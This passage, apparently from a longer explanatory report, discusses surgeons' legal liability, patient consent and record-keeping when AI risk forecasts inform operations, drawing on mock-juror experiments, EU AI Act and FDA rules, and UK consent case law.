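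The 2020 study also excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished it because they failed comprehension questions, and it lost more people from some groups than others. Of the 1,356 it analysed, 401 had read about a doctor accepting standard advice, but only 284 about a doctor rejecting unusual advice. If the groups were equal at the start, the study kept 78% of the first and 55% of the second. This is less worrying because Tobia and colleagues report that the results held when they included everyone.

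Neither experiment had a version without AI, so they can't show whether consulting AI raises or lowers a doctor's liability overall. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) did include such a version in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They told 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

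| Share who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI had found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI had missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right raised the share who sided against the radiologist by 17 and 14 percentage points. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong lowered it by only six and two points, differences that could be due to chance. On these figures, an AI's finding is more likely to count against a doctor than in the doctor's favour.

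Some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes, for instance that half of its alarms were false. This made them more sympathetic to the radiologist in the brain bleed case. The effect in the cancer case was smaller and could have been due to chance.

If a surgeon is sued over the death of a patient after an operation that a program advised against, the jury would know about the death and see a forecast that seemed to predict it. It would help the surgeon to point out that with a forecast 30% risk of death, 70 of 100 such patients would be expected to survive.

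These results apply to surgery only to a limited extent. Operating and not operating can both be standard care, as in the uncertain cases that Sacks and colleagues gave to surgeons. No experiment has tested how jurors judge a surgeon who overrides the program in such cases. Jurors might give the program's advice more weight when standard practice favours neither choice. Real jurors would also hear from expert witnesses on both sides, and most claims settle before a trial.

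Still, doctors who expect this kind of blame have a selfish reason to follow a forecast they doubt. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists and other physicians worried about their legal position if their assessment of a patient differed from the tool's.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and on the organisations that use them. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as of July 2026, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output in any particular situation.

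The European Commission's *Article 26* requires users of a system, such as hospitals, to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Users must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to believe it is dangerous, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The 2028 date applies to most surgical forecasts, because European law generally treats software that informs treatment decisions as a medical device. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August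 2030. In the meantime, hospitals must help their staff understand AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

The requirements could still change. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the 2026 compromise kept them subject to those requirements, but the revision of medical device law is still to come.

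The rule on automation bias may be hard to apply even once it is in force, because an inspector can check whether a warning appears on the screen but not whether a tired surgeon is aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the rule focuses on suppliers and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision software only if it counts as a medical device. Software for clinicians falls outside that definition if it meets four conditions:

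- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works from medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines.
- It supports the clinician's judgement and does not replace it.
- It lets the clinician review the basis of a recommendation independently.

Under its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), the FDA does not intend, for example, to enforce the device rules for a program that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning and shared decisions. It would regulate a similar program that used medical images, or one that predicted death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate care.

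This policy is looser than before. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a version issued earlier that month, explains that under the 2022 guidance software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid regulation. But Cooley also lists software that predicts a patient's response to treatment as an example of a regulated device, so it is less clear how the agency would treat a forecast of how much an operation will help.

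The FDA still regulates programs that make forecasts in emergencies. It reasons that a clinician in a hurry can't review the basis of a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. A program like the one in Moscow would therefore need to meet the device rules today. Cooley points out that the agency's only citation for this reasoning is a 2004 aeronautics paper, and the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues only partly supports it. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a program's exemption from the device rules would not show that a surgeon used it carefully.

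Surgical colleges leave the decision with the surgeon. The American College of Surgeons' *Statements on Principles* makes the attending surgeon personally responsible for the patient's welfare throughout an operation. In England, the Royal College of Surgeons' *The High-Risk General Surgical Patient* (2018) classes patients as high-risk if their forecast risk of death is 5% or more. It recommends that consultants attend these patients' operations and that the patients go to critical care afterwards. The forecast affects how the hospital staffs the operation, but it doesn't determine whether the surgeon should operate.

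### What the patient has to be told

The leading British case on consent concerned Nadine Montgomery, whose diabetes meant a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal delivery. Her obstetrician did not mention the risk, believing that serious injury was very unlikely and that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities.

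In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

The court did not consider computed forecasts, but the test is easy to apply to them. A 20% risk of death is plainly material. Most patients will care more about the risk than about whether the figure came from a calculator or the surgeon's experience, so the law probably doesn't require surgeons to explain the source every time.

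If a calculator gives a risk of 20% and the surgeon believes it is 5%, the surgeon should normally tell the patient both figures and the reason for preferring the lower one, because a reasonable patient might refuse the operation at 20%. The patient does not need to hear about the 20% if it came from a wrong entry that the surgeon has since corrected.

The Supreme Court later gave surgeons more freedom over which treatments to mention. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), it held that a doctor decides which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports the choice. If a program recommends an operation that the surgeon considers hopeless, they may not have to offer it. The program's recommendation doesn't count as medical opinion, though a lawyer could cite it and ask why other surgeons would have agreed with the refusal.

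Surgeons can't withhold a poor forecast simply to preserve hope. *Montgomery* allows a doctor to withhold information only if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. But patients may decline to hear the forecast, which matters for people like the glioblastoma patients who feared losing hope.

A patient can win a consent case even if the surgeon operated well. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon failed to warn a woman about a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage from spinal surgery, and the damage occurred. The House of Lords found the surgeon liable although she might have accepted the same risk on another day. A calculator could supply this kind of figure, though the case did not involve a computed forecast.

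Some American states base what doctors must disclose on what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others on what doctors usually disclose. Glenn Cohen, in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), argued that existing law generally gives patients little basis to sue a doctor for not mentioning that AI helped form a recommendation. Since 2025, Texas has required doctors to disclose the use of AI for diagnosis, but this requirement may not cover forecasts of surgical outcome. The European AI Act's duty to inform people applies to the sensitive uses it lists, not to medical devices in general.

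Doctors have sometimes done much less than professional bodies recommend. *Knowing the Risk*, a 2011 British review of deaths and care around surgery, recommended that doctors tell patients their risk of death and write it on the consent form. It found that only 7.5% of high-risk patients had this figure on their forms.

### Does a named overseer have control?

All these rules assume that a person who has the final say also has some control over the result. Madeleine Clare Elish challenges this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can similarly protect the system and its makers by absorbing the blame when it fails. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew misunderstood what the aircraft was doing.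 Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying in such conditions.

Ben Green makes a related argument about public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring oversight can therefore make a faulty algorithm seem safe and let the agency that adopted it avoid responsibility. Green would instead make institutions justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to democratic review.

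Surgeons could be held responsible for forecast errors they couldn't spot. Danish surgeons had to tick a box before seeing an AID-SURG forecast, which provides evidence about who is responsible but doesn't help anyone notice an error. *Human, All Too Human?* raises the same worry about radiologists, who may have to answer for approving AI results they can't understand.

But surgeons usually have far more control than Elish's pilots had. A surgeon planning a cancer operation has examined the patient, has days to order another test, and can refuse to operate. The decision is the surgeon's from the start, rather than one taken over from a machine at the last moment. Clinicians also use this freedom, as the teams in the simulated cancer meetings did when they departed from the model's risk groups. In the Wisconsin bail study, the judge did better than the program would have, which also counts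 against the idea that human oversight never works.

The reply is much weaker for a surgeon who has ten minutes to decide and needs a manager's permission to depart from the forecast. Article 26 requires authority and support but does not mention time, whereas the FDA's guidance treats lack of time as a reason to regulate the software.

With plenty of time, a careful surgeon can notice a wrong entry or a bleeding tumour, but even then can't tell by examining one patient that a forecast of 12% should have been 18%. Finding that error takes the records of many patients, which the hospital and developer have. It would be fair to hold surgeons responsible for their entries and their use of the figure, and the hospital and developer responsible for calibration. Green's demand for evidence from institutions fits this division and still lets the surgeon make the decision.

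A hospital that claims its surgeons are in control could look at what happens when they disagree with the program. If surgeons never override it, the program may be excellent, or they may feel unable to object. Giving them practice cases with forecasts known to be wrong would help show which.

### What the record should contain

A record made for accountability has to let an outsider reconstruct what the surgeon knew at the time. A short entry could be enough:

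*Bowel surgery calculator, version 3.2, 14:10. Risk of death within 30 days 12%, albumin result missing. My estimate beforehand was 6%. Heart scan at 16:00 normal. I recommend surgery. Discussed both figures and the option of no operation with the patient, who wants to go ahead.*

The version number would let an expert run the same model again and check whether the software was at fault. The missing blood result shows what the surgeon could have checked. Other surgeons would need the reason for going ahead to judge the override, and the last sentence covers consent. If the surgeon had decided before opening the calculator, or had never seen the forecast, the entry should record that, because a court might otherwise assume that the surgeon had ignored a warning.

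Software could fill in much of this automatically. The FDA already recommends that programs alert clinicians to missing or unexpected entries, so a hospital could save those alerts with the forecast. The hospital should also save what was known at the time about the model's accuracy, because the AI's error rate mattered a lot to mock jurors in the brain bleed case.

The AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs for six months, which is too short for this purpose. In England, patients generally have three years to bring a claim, starting from the injury or from when they learned of it. A hospital that keeps the forecast only in the program's log could delete it before a patient brings a claim, so staff should copy it into the patient's notes.

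Permanent records have a drawback. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions store AI findings permanently with the images, and describes false alarms as a source of stress for radiologists. Surgeons who expect a lawyer to read every entry may write to protect themselves or avoid opening the calculator. Recording the time of each entry and keeping later changes visible would at least make it harder to add a convincing reason after a patient has died.
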